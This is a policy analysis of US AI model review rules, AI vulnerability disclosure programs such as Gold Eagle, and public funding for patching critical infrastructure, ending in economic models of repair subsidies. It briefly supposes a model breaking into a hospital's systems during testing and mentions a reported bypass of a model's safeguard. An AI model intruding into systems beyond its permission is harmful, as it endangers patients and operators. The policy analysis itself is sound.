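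The controls could cost more than paying the people who check them. They are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Taking this seriously might require a company to slow its training runs or delay a release until it had fixed a problem, though a company could also write weak standards and still meet every deadline.

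Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which is the weakness Anderson saw in Common Criteria, where vendors could look for a lenient laboratory. An audit on those terms would be cheap for the developer but would give the public little assurance.

### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers could turn parts of this system into legal duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to satisfy both federal and state rules.

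The FRONTIER Act, which Conner considers an early attempt at the rules he wants, would probably add the least cost because it would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its cost would depend mainly on how quickly the regulator worked, because a developer like the one in the example would lose up to $18.5 million in sales for each extra day of review.

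The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model causes unintended harm to outsiders. Hosting evaluators would add a modest expense, but the liability has no obvious upper limit. If a model broke into a hospital's systems during a test, the developer might have to pay for both the damage and the investigation.

A narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce clear authority over remote access to export-controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department may not have had that authority in June. If the bill passed, developers would have a weaker case against another letter like the one Anthropic received, and more reason to pay for nationality checks.

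### Does the burden slow defenders?

When the government restricted Mythos 5 in June, it also took the model away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. Security specialists organised by Alex Stamos wrote an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Some operators of critical infrastructure regained access after two weeks.

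An ordinary review could slow defenders too, because trusted partners get the model only after the government has reviewed it. If defenders could otherwise get the model six months before attackers have an equally capable one, a 30-day wait would use up a sixth of that head start. The loss is smaller if officials use the time to find flaws and report them. The delay also matters less to the many open-source maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle.

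The argument for review is that it could prevent attacks. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost large US companies an estimated $5.4 billion. If a review cost $92 million and lowered the chance of a loss that size by 2 percentage points, its expected benefit would slightly exceed its cost. A review that cost $554 million would have to lower the chance by about 10 points to break even. Lost sales overstate the cost to society because some customers buy from a competitor instead, although those who go without the model also lose something.

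Nobody has published evidence of how much a review lowers the risk. The June episode suggests that outside testing can find real problems, since Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time, according to FutureSearch. But Amazon's researchers found the problem after the model's release, so the episode does not show that government testers would have found it in the 30 days before release.

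Passing a review might also benefit a developer. Customers can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so a trusted test could help a careful developer charge more. The section 3 tests are badly suited to this because their results are classified. A customer may learn that the government cleared a model, but not what the model could do or how strict the test was. Approval might still reassure a bank that fears suddenly losing access to a model, a fear partly caused by the government's actions in June.

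Critics also worry about competition from abroad. One analyst told Fortune (2026) that the June order could have a "chilling effect" on research and push foreign customers towards their own countries' models. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its filing that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. Companies selling shares have to list such risks, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects this to happen. The argument is stronger against sudden bans than against a predictable 30-day review, because foreign customers can plan for a month's delay but not for a product's sudden withdrawal.

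### What smaller and open-weight developers would face

Reviews cost large companies less in proportion to their size. The $8 million a year for staff and computing is about 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would be 8 per cent for a developer with $100 million in annual revenue. A small company is also less likely to have employees with security clearances or lawyers who know export law.

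Many small developers may never have to pay this cost, because the label covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. But the threshold is secret. If officials keep it fixed while those abilities spread, more small companies will cross it each year. A threshold that rises with the best models would keep most of them out. The NSA's deputy director wants the agency to have access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), which would extend the burden well beyond the largest companies.

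*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government showed the finished framework to selected companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Large developers that have read the rules can plan their tests and release dates around them, while a small developer has to guess and may pay for work it doesn't need or discover late that its model is covered.

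In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let them influence the rules in their own favour. The signatories accepted that some details might have to stay secret. Publishing the rest would cost the government very little and would remove much of the disadvantage for companies that now have to guess what it contains, though they would still face the fixed cost of taking part.

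Open-weight developers publish the files that make up a model so that anyone can download and run it. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June and return it with a better filter, but open-weight developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. For this reason, Leicht expects in *Locked Down* that security officials will put their hardest questions to open-weight developers first, and later to companies that sell access to their models.

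A reviewer has good reason to take longer over a permanent release or to refuse it. The developer could offer trusted partners remote access during the review, but it would then need to run a hosted service like those of its larger competitors. If it gives the model away, it may lose few sales during the wait, but it could lose users to a rival that publishes first, and that rival may well be Chinese. US defenders and attackers can already download GLM 5.1, the Chinese model that Provos tried, without waiting for the NSA.

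## What public help exists, and does it reach the repair work?

Executive Order 14409, which set up the review of new models in Section 3, also covers defence. In Section 2, the government promises tools for small operators, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and a search for grant money. Other public programs pay for threat warnings, new equipment or recovery after an attack. Few pay for the hours that engineers spend testing and installing patches.

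### What section 2 offers small operators

A White House order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, "facilitate access" to security tools for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include the strongest AI models where appropriate. But the order doesn't specify who pays for them, and it depends on money that Congress has already approved. It gives a rural hospital no funds, and CISA's directives don't require the hospital to act because they bind only federal agencies.

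Even free access to AI tools would cover very little of the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. Provos paid $150 to have Anthropic's Opus model investigate a medium-sized program. In the earlier example, a water utility spent $36,000 testing one patch and installing it at 20 pumping stations. If taxpayers paid for the search and the utility paid for the rest, the public share would be 0.4 per cent. AI tools could also help the utility work out more quickly which devices a flaw affects, but staff would still have to travel to the pumping stations to install the patch.

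The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, to find out by early July whether any grant programs had money for "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". OMB does not appear to have published its conclusion. The instruction doesn't mention repair, even though the cost of detection has fallen more than that of any other step. Better detection might still help with specialised equipment that outsiders rarely examine, or reduce the number of false alarms. For popular open-source code, it would mostly add to a backlog of reports that maintainers already cannot clear.

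One instruction gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies. A small utility would benefit only indirectly, for example if CISA had more staff to answer its questions.

### How Gold Eagle works

On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle. It collects vulnerability reports from government and industry, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the results to whoever can make the repair. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The launch statement mentions open-source and infrastructure partners without naming any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle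 initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join.

Reports come in through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software ranks the reports, and the institute's coordination team, CERT/CC, decides which ones to take up with vendors. CISA intends this to supplement private organisations' work, according to ExecutiveGov. Companies can still report flaws in the usual way.

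Gold Eagle cannot order vendors to write patches or operators to install them, and reporting to it is voluntary. A White House official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would help fix flaws, which would go beyond checking them. The administration has not announced the team's size, who pays the engineers, or a budget for the clearinghouse. The launch statement describes the program as using "existing authorities and resources".

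The government does not appear to have published any results by early December. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that officials should record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

### What removing duplicates could save

A clearinghouse can lower repair costs by filtering out duplicate reports, even if it doesn't pay for patches. Suppose finders send maintainers 5,000 reports, of which 1,500 are duplicates, and a maintainer spends two hours on each duplicate. Filtering out all the duplicates would save 3,000 hours, worth $300,000 at $100 an hour. If a repair takes 20 hours, maintainers could use that time to fix another 150 flaws.

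The saving shrinks quickly as fewer finders take part, because the clearinghouse can match two reports only if it receives both. If it receives a random half of all reports, it will have both reports for only a quarter of duplicate pairs.

| Share of reports sent to the clearinghouse | Duplicates caught | Hours saved | Extra repairs possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1,500 | 3,000 | 150 |
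| 50 per cent | 375 | 750 | About 38 |
| 10 per cent | 15 | 30 | 1 or 2 |

These numbers are invented, and reports wouldn't arrive at random. If the few companies that produce most AI-found reports all joined, the clearinghouse could catch many duplicates even if independent researchers didn't join. Moussouris doubted that it would reduce duplicate searching much, since researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from scanning the same code.

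If five agencies each planned a search as large as Anthropic's $20,000 search of OpenBSD, sharing a single search would save $80,000. But some of the repeated work would have been useful, because one search can find flaws that another misses.

### The experts' doubts

Moussouris also said that CERT/CC did not have the funding for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. A rough calculation suggests this problem would be cheap to fix. Anthropic alone was sending maintainers about 21 reports a day, or 147 a week. If an analyst can handle ten a week, its reports would occupy 15 analysts. At $150,000 each, they would cost $2.25 million a year, less than a thousandth of CISA's budget. Finding 15 people with the right skills might be harder than funding them.

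The checking may be less valuable than officials expected. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, said organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at filtering out false findings. Curl's experience in November suggests false findings are still a problem, though.

Alex Stamos, who had organised the June letter about Anthropic's models, saw no need for a government clearinghouse. He thought private companies were doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Industry groups have set up several coordination projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Stamos and Lorenc both work for security companies, so they have an interest in a large private role, but Moussouris and a former Homeland Security official raised similar concerns about duplication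 or the Treasury's lack of experience.

VINCE is also an obvious target for attackers, because it holds unpatched flaws in many products.

Several of the experts thought Gold Eagle could be most useful late in the process. The government knows which industries hostile states and criminal gangs target, so it could tell vendors what to fix first and operators what to install first. It could also suggest mitigations for equipment that an operator can't patch. In March the security company Mandiant reported that patches arrived seven days after exploits on average, so many operators will need a mitigation before they can get a patch.

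Gold Eagle could also publicise patches that users have written for unsupported versions of open-source software. That would have helped some of the websites running old versions of PHP in October, although their owners would still have had to trust and install the patch.

Better information helps only an organisation that can act on it. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organisations still lack the basic processes for handling vulnerability reports. Sending them checked reports faster could just move the queue from the clearinghouse to their own inboxes.

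The program's legal basis is uncertain too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. A White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. A stopgap bill that the House approved in September extends it only until 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). If the law lapses, companies may get some protection from contracts with the government, as Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests, but each would have to pay a lawyer to check.

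### CISA's services, staff and budget

CISA offers infrastructure operators free scans of their internet-facing systems. A small water utility that signs up gets regular reports of flaws it would probably have missed. The scans don't reach controllers on an internal network, and CISA doesn't install the patches.

In September, CISA stopped publishing its weekly roundup of new vulnerabilities and moved towards helping organisations decide which flaws matter, according to Geller (2026), *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*. This was probably reasonable, since a small utility can do more with a short list of urgent flaws than with a complete list.

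Prioritising for others takes experienced staff, and CISA has lost many. It began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and lost roughly a third of them within a year. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on AI threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that the chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was leaving in the autumn. CISA has also been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

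Congress has tried to reverse some of the losses. A January 2026 spending agreement set CISA's budget at $2.6 billion and included staffing requirements, according to The National CIO Review's *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reports that part of the aim was to fill "critical" positions. Much of CISA's money protects federal networks, so the total is a poor measure of how much help a private hospital or town utility receives.

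### Grants for states and towns

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program comes closer to paying for repair. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law with $1 billion over four years: $200 million in 2022, $400 million in 2023, $300 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025. States must normally pass at least 80 per cent of the money to local governments, some of which run water systems or hospitals.

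Tennessee has received $21 million. The state's chief information officer, Kristin Darby, told Congress that it had used the money to secure almost 90,000 endpoints, such as laptops and servers, and train more than 21,000 local employees, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program’s renewal* (2026). That is at most $233 an endpoint, since the same money paid for the training. The state also bought software to detect intruders, firewalls, disaster recovery systems and managed services for places with no IT staff.

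Of these, the managed services are the most likely to include someone who installs patches. The monitoring software makes it easier to notice an attack through an unpatched flaw, but it doesn't remove the flaw. The Government Accountability Office counted 839 projects nationally, worth $172 million, by August 2024. The projects averaged about $205,000 and included new equipment, contractors, policies and better sign-in methods. Neither set of figures shows how many patches the money paid for.

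Smaller places also have trouble claiming the grants because they must find part of the money themselves. The local share rose from 10 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2025, when a $100,000 project needed $40,000 from the state or the town. New York's security director, Colin Ahern, asked Congress to drop the requirement.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program has nearly run out of money. Its legal authority lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it in November without funding new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (2025). A later extension ran to September 2026. The House has passed a ten-year renewal, but the Senate's one-year version had not moved beyond committee when NACo's *Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* reported on it. NACo, which represents county governments, wants the program renewed.

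Renewing the program without funding it would not pay for next year's patches. Darby warned that towns would lose subscriptions and managed services when their grants ended. Outside groups have asked for $4.5 billion over two years, which per year is nine times the program's average funding. A much smaller amount would be more useful for patching if it arrived every year, because a town can hardly hire an engineer on a grant that may end in September.

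The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends threat warnings to state and local governments and helps them respond to attacks, now charges for membership. Until September 2025, it received about $27 million a year in federal funding, or roughly $1,500 for each of its more than 18,000 members. Towns can't use their federal grants to pay the fees, but Ahern wants the rules changed to allow it.

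Some states have started their own programs. In August 2026 California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program for state systems and critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, the program is meant to help find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. Strengthening networks could include installing patches.

### Money for water systems and hospitals

The drinking water State Revolving Fund is the largest public source of money for US water equipment, and it helped Russellville replace its control system. The 2021 infrastructure law added $11.7 billion to the fund over five years, ending in September 2026. A utility can borrow from the fund to buy more secure controllers, but that project has to compete for money with work on leaking pipes and treatment plants.

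The Environmental Protection Agency has a smaller grant program for protecting drinking water against cyberattacks and natural hazards. In 2025 it offered just over $9 million, but only to systems serving at least 10,000 people. That excludes more than 90 per cent of US community water systems, including those least able to afford their own engineer.

Rural hospitals have access to a much larger sum. A 2025 law created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030 and lets them spend it on cybersecurity. If states spent 1 per cent of the money on cybersecurity and divided that among roughly 2,000 rural hospitals, each would get about $50,000 a year, a third of the cost of one engineer. But states can also spend the money on many other things, and the same law reduces future Medicaid spending, so hospitals will have other budget shortfalls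 to cover.

The federal government has also paid for research that could make repairs cheaper. In 2024 the health research agency ARPA-H announced more than $50 million for UPGRADE, a program to build software that finds flaws in hospital equipment, tests repairs on a digital model of the hospital's network, and installs them with little interruption. The goal is to cut the whole process to days. UPGRADE is one of the few public programs designed around testing and installing repairs, but hospitals can't use the software until researchers have a working version.

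In another programme, the defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for AI systems that both find and patch flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The competition showed that AI could write many of the patches cheaply, but planted flaws are easier to judge than real ones, and the score did not depend on whether any operator installed the patches.

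### What European governments pay for

Germany pays open-source maintainers directly. Its Sovereign Tech Agency has put more than €23.5 million into important open-source projects since 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Can open source secure Europe's digital infrastructure?*. That is roughly €8 million a year over about three years. In 2024 the agency agreed to pay about €158,000, close to the yearly cost of one engineer, for maintenance of FFmpeg, whose developers later complained about Google's bug reports.

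This money pays for maintainers' time, so it reaches repair work that AI credits often miss, but the amounts are small. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that organisations worldwide contributed about $7.7 billion of labour to open-source projects in 2023, nearly a thousand times what the German agency spends in a year. Companies mostly choose work that suits their own products, and the institute argues that private funders and volunteers may prefer attractive new features to security and maintenance. Eight million euros can therefore help a neglected library a great deal, though it can support only a small fraction of such libraries.

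The European Commission's open-source strategy encourages EU bodies to reuse public code and contribute to it. Elcano criticises such initiatives for not settling who will maintain the software. Some of the Commission's past spending favoured discovery over repair. In 2022 it set aside €200,000 to reward people who found flaws in five open-source programs, including the office suite LibreOffice. A finder could earn up to €5,000 for a flaw and a 20 per cent bonus for supplying a fix, though after 2026 fixing a flaw may well become harder than finding it.

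The EU Cybersecurity Reserve keeps private security firms under contract to help governments, infrastructure operators and EU bodies respond to serious cyber incidents. In 2025 the Commission gave the EU's cybersecurity agency €36 million to run the reserve for three years. The firms can use contracted hours not needed for incidents to help with preparation, such as testing an operator's defences. These tests may uncover flaws, but the operator still has to fix them.

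Britain has paid for installation more directly, though mainly after a disaster. In 2018, a year after the WannaCry attack, the government promised £150 million over three years to improve the National Health Service's cybersecurity, and it signed an agreement with Microsoft that let NHS organisations upgrade to Windows 10. The NHS could not raise its prices, and the funded work included replacing outdated software. The sum exceeded WannaCry's estimated £92 million cost, so the spending could pay for itself only if it prevented further attacks or brought other benefits.

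A smaller British scheme comes closest to the help a three-person utility would need. In 2023 the government began paying for about 20 hours of expert help for some small charities and legal aid firms, to bring them up to a basic security standard called Cyber Essentials. The standard requires organisations to install patches for serious flaws within 14 days. At $100 an hour, the help would cost about $2,000 per organisation. This kind of help suits an office with ordinary computers better than a pumping station, and somebody still has to install new patches after the expert leaves.

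### The programs compared

Many of the yearly amounts below also cover work unrelated to vulnerabilities, so adding them up would greatly overstate the public money available for repair.

| Program | Yearly amount | Step funded | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant review under Executive Order 14409 | None announced | Finding | Developers of AI detection tools |
| Gold Eagle | No separate budget announced | Checking, with some help in fixing | Vendors, maintainers and operators, as information or engineers' time |
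| CISA | $2.6 billion for the whole agency | Finding and setting priorities | Federal agencies, and operators that use its free services |
| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | $250 million on average, 2022 to 2025 | General protection, with some installing | State and local governments |
| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center | No core federal support since September 2025, about $27 million before | Threat warnings and incident response | State and local governments |
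| Drinking water State Revolving Fund, 2021 supplement | About $2.3 billion for all purposes, 2022 to 2026 | Replacing equipment | Water systems, mostly as loans |
| EPA drinking water resilience grants | Just over $9 million in 2025 | Protection and equipment | Water systems serving at least 10,000 people |
| Rural Health Transformation Program | $10 billion for all purposes, 2026 to 2030 | Whatever states choose, including security equipment | States, for rural health providers |
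| UPGRADE | More than $50 million in total | Research on finding, testing and installing | Research teams |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, Germany | About €8 million | Fixing and maintenance | Open-source projects |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | €12 million | Response to attacks, with some testing | Governments, operators and EU bodies, through private security firms |
| NHS cybersecurity funding, UK | £50 million, 2018 to 2021 | Installing and upgrading | NHS organisations |

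## Should taxpayers or AI developers pay for repairs in critical infrastructure?

Few existing public programs pay anyone to test and install patches. Days after the WannaCry attack, Bellovin (2017), a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested that general taxes should pay for patching if software companies could not, because all of society bears the cost of insecure software. In 2026, according to the security company ReversingLabs, former CISA director Jen Easterly proposed that frontier AI developers anchor a $1 billion fund for securing open-source code.

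### The argument for public money

The case for using taxes has four premises:

1. An outage harms people who are not the operator's customers. The operator ignores that harm when it sets its budget, so it spends too little on repairs.
2. Some operators cannot raise their prices to pay for repairs.
3. Many operators run the same code. One repair helps them all, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for it.
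4. Foreign states are among the attackers, and defending a country against them is the government's job.

If these are true, taxpayers should pay for at least some repairs.

The harm to outsiders is clearest when an attack spreads from one machine to the next. In 2001 Microsoft released a patch for its web server software, but too few people installed it. Less than a month later, the Code Red worm was spreading through the flaw, according to Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches*. Each unpatched computer it infected could be used to attack others. Banks can also harm outsiders by failing at the same time. The Eclipse Foundation cites a May 2026 warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI makes such failures more likely where many institutions run the same systems, which could disrupt payments and damage confidence.

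The argument also applies, though less clearly, to hospitals, whose harmed patients are also their customers. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from a US think tank, reports that 17 per cent of US hospitals said ransomware had seriously harmed patients, and that a critical security update for hospital equipment takes 491 days on average. A hospital may still lose little income by putting repairs off, because a patient in an ambulance can't compare hospitals' patching records and Medicare pays a careless hospital much the same as a careful one.

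This argument applies less well to a small town's water system. Most of the people an outage would hurt also pay for the system, and many of them can vote for the council or board that runs it. If they understand the risk, they can decide how much protection to buy.

The case for outside funding is weaker for many operators, because those whose failure would do the most harm to outsiders can often pay for repairs themselves. A failure at a large electric utility could black out a region, but the utility can usually recover its costs. A water system serving 570 people may be unable to afford an engineer, but its failure would do little harm outside the town. Rural hospitals have a stronger case than most, since an attack can endanger patients' lives and fixed payments limit how much the hospital can recover.

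A shortage of money is by itself a poor reason to restrict a grant to software repairs, because a rural hospital with an extra $150,000 might help its patients more by hiring nurses. The restriction makes sense if the hospital would otherwise give too little weight to the harm an attack would do to others.

The premise about shared code is the most convincing, at least for patches to the shared code itself. IFP cites an estimate that 70 per cent of the code in commercial use comes from open-source libraries. It calls open-source security a classic market failure, because one attacker can make millions from a flaw while the benefit of fixing it is spread thinly over everyone who uses the code. Companies can sometimes solve this themselves. The Elcano Royal Institute describes how 11 European car manufacturers and suppliers agreed to build vehicle software together. Thousands of water utilities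 would find it much harder to organise than a small group that knew what it needed, and many don't know which libraries their equipment contains. Even so, shared code is a much stronger reason to pay maintainers than to pay a technician to install the patch on one town's pumps.

IFP warns that a foreign enemy could "flip the off switch" on much of American society in a war. A utility has little reason to budget for wartime attacks, but it should fix many of the same flaws anyway because criminals can use them too, just as a factory locks its doors even though the army guards the border. The foreign threat is a reason for public money to cover whatever extra protection a hostile state makes necessary. A reader of Bellovin's article objected that taxpayers were already paying for defence through the National Security Agency, and that the agency was failing. He had some reason to complain, since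 WannaCry spread with an attack tool that the agency had developed and lost control of.

### The smallest subsidy that changes the decision

Suppose a patch would cost an operator $50,000 to install, save it $30,000 in expected attack losses, and save other people $60,000. Society would gain $40,000, but the operator would lose $20,000, so it would not install the patch. A subsidy of more than $20,000 would make patching worthwhile for the operator.

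| Arrangement | Operator | Other people | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Patch required by law, no subsidy | −$20,000 | +$60,000 | $0 | +$40,000 |
| Patch with the smallest subsidy | $0 | +$60,000 | −$20,000 | +$40,000 |
| Patch with the full cost paid | +$30,000 | +$60,000 | −$50,000 | +$40,000 |

The total is the same in the last three rows because a subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the operator. But taxes also discourage some work and investment. If the economy loses another 30 cents for each dollar raised, society's gain falls to $34,000 with the smallest subsidy and to $25,000 if taxpayers pay the full bill.

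A law requiring operators to install the patch would get it installed without public money. That works well for a utility that can spread the $20,000 cost across its customers' bills, but a hospital with a fixed income would have to cut something else.

A requirement can also force operators to install patches that cost more than they're worth. If another operator had to spend $150,000 for the same $90,000 of benefits, requiring it to patch would leave society $60,000 worse off. An offer of $20,000 would not persuade that operator to patch, so society would avoid the loss.

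India's computer emergency team expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already using them, and other exposed critical flaws within a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Andrey Lukashenkov of the vulnerability data company Vulners told the magazine that such deadlines could become "a logistical nightmare" for large organisations and lead to rushed fixes.

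### When does a subsidy beat a mandate or a tax?

*Network Software Security and User Incentives*, a 2006 paper by the economists Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, models this choice. In the model, attacks spread between unpatched users, so each person who patches also protects others. The paper compares four policies: leaving users alone, making everyone patch, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing everyone who uses the software.

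A simplified example shows why a rebate can do better than a mandate. Suppose 100 operators run the same software and a patch costs each of them $50,000. Each unpatched operator expects to lose $1,000 for every operator that is still unpatched, including itself. If nobody patched, each would expect to lose $100,000, so some decide to patch. Operators stop patching when 50 remain unpatched, because each of those expects to lose $50,000, the same amount the patch would cost.

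If *u* operators stay unpatched, the total cost to all 100 is

*C*(*u*) = $50,000 × (100 − *u*) + $1,000 × *u*².

This is lowest when *u* is 25. At that point, an unpatched operator expects to lose only $25,000, so persuading the other 75 to patch takes a rebate of $25,000.

| Policy | Unpatched operators | Cost of patching | Attack losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
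| Everyone must patch | 0 | $5.0 million | $0 | $5.0 million |
| $25,000 rebate | 25 | $3.75 million | $0.63 million | $4.38 million |

The mandate costs as much as doing nothing because the last patches cost more than the losses they prevent. When only ten operators are unpatched, one more patch costs $50,000 and prevents $19,000 of losses. Whoever funds the rebates pays the operators about $1.9 million in total. A $25,000 fine for each unpatched operator would produce the same number of patches, but the operators would bear the cost.

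In August and Tunca's model, users differ in how much they value the software, and they can stop using it. For paid software, they found that a rebate is the best policy when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high. If either is low, it is better to leave users alone. A pump controller with a dangerous flaw seems to fit the first case and an office laptop the second.

The result does not show that taxpayers should pay the rebate, though. A profit-maximising vendor would often offer one itself, because customers value safer software. Tunca told Government Technology that the most practical approach was for vendors to make patches easier to install and more reliable. In *Comments on Incentives To Adopt Improved Cybersecurity Practices*, August and Tunca (2013) told the US Commerce Department that the government should sometimes make vendors provide a subsidy when they have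 no reason of their own to offer one.

For free software, the 2006 model supports a tax on use unless both the risk and the cost of patching are low. The tax reduces risk by deterring people who gain little from the software and are least likely to patch it. It would do little for infrastructure. A hospital can't stop using a free library that a manufacturer has built into its scanners, and a tax wouldn't make the scanners easier to patch.

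In later work, from 2011, the two economists separate zero-day attacks, which come before a patch exists, from attacks that come after. In their 2013 comments, they summarised its recommendations for the short term, which covers existing products, and the long term, which allows providers time to build safer ones.

| Zero-day risk | Short term, cheap to patch | Short term, costly to patch | Long term, cheap to patch | Long term, costly to patch |
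|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No extra liability | Subsidies | Security standards | Security standards |
| High | Subsidies | No extra liability | Subsidies | Security standards |

If attackers use AI to find more flaws before a patch is available, an operator with expensive equipment moves from the top row to the bottom row, where a short-term subsidy is no longer recommended under the model. The operator would pay a lot for a patch and still face much of the risk. Money for mitigations, such as separating pump controls from the office network, might then do more good.

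August and Tunca meant the table mainly for companies that provide networks. For infrastructure operators that only use networks, they thought subsidies were likely to help more than liability, but they called for more research. They also warned that standards can be expensive to enforce, in which case subsidies may be the best alternative.

A later study, *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, considers charging customers for the right to decide when they patch and giving discounts to those who accept automatic updates. This could work well for offices, but a utility that has to test every update before installing it would pay extra.

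### Objections to repair subsidies

Subsidies can reward operators for delaying repairs. If one town pays for its own patches and its neighbour waits and gets a grant, the first town will probably wait next time. An operator that would gain $10,000 by patching today still has a reason to delay if it expects a $20,000 grant in six months and thinks it can survive until then. A government can reduce this problem by paying only for flaws published after the program starts, so that operators don't profit from old backlogs. It could also pay operators that patched before applying, though this would cost more.

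Public money might also reduce the pressure on vendors to make secure products. Darren Death (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Case for Systems Security Engineering*, argues that faster patching treats the symptoms, while the underlying problem is that companies design products without security in mind. If taxpayers pay to install every patch, customers have less reason to demand products that need fewer of them.

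August and Tunca found in their 2011 model that the provider invests less in security when users receive subsidies for protecting themselves. Society can still be better off if the risk is high and users can protect themselves almost completely, because it is sometimes cheaper for them to do the work. Better design comes too late for equipment already in use, and Death accepts that operators will have to isolate old systems they can't rebuild. A government could limit subsidies to products sold before vendors had a legal duty to patch them, or refuse to subsidise new purchases from vendors that don't promise long support.

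Some of the subsidy money will pay for work that operators would have done anyway. Suppose ten operators each take the $20,000 subsidy and six would have patched without it. Taxpayers spend $200,000 on four extra patches, or $50,000 each, which is still less than the $60,000 that each patch saves other people. If eight would have patched anyway, each extra patch costs taxpayers $100,000. The payments to those eight are a transfer, so society has not lost the full $200,000, but taxpayers could reasonably object to them.

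Strict eligibility rules can prevent this waste, but they can also deter everyone from applying, as the rules for the federal incentive for electric utilities may have done.

A shortage of engineers is harder to solve with money. If a region has 1,000 qualified engineers who earn $150,000 each and are fully employed, $15 million in grants could raise their pay by 10 per cent without producing any extra patches. Over several years, higher pay would attract more people and give employers a reason to train them. In the short term, a subsidy helps most if it lets existing engineers do more, for example by funding a test system that several towns share.

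### Designs for repair funding

With matching funds, the operator pays part of each bill. In the example, a grant covering just over 40 per cent of the $50,000 would be enough. Paying a share discourages operators from buying work they don't need, but the poorest may be unable to pay even that. A sliding scale would help by having a profitable utility pay a large share and a hospital that is losing money pay little or nothing.

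Under payment on verified repair, the operator gets the money once the device is running the fixed version. This would stop a grant from being spent on reports and consultants' fees instead of repairs. Office computers can often report their software version automatically, but somebody may have to visit a pumping station to check. Operators without savings would need some of the money in advance. The program would also have to pay more for difficult, urgent repairs, since a flat payment for each patch would encourage operators to do the easy ones.

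Shared repair teams would travel between small operators. If each of the roughly 40,000 small US water systems needs a tenth of an engineer's time, as in the earlier example, the teams would need 4,000 engineers, which is more people than CISA employed at the start of 2025. They would cost $600 million a year. A government would have to start with the most exposed systems and expand the teams as it found staff.

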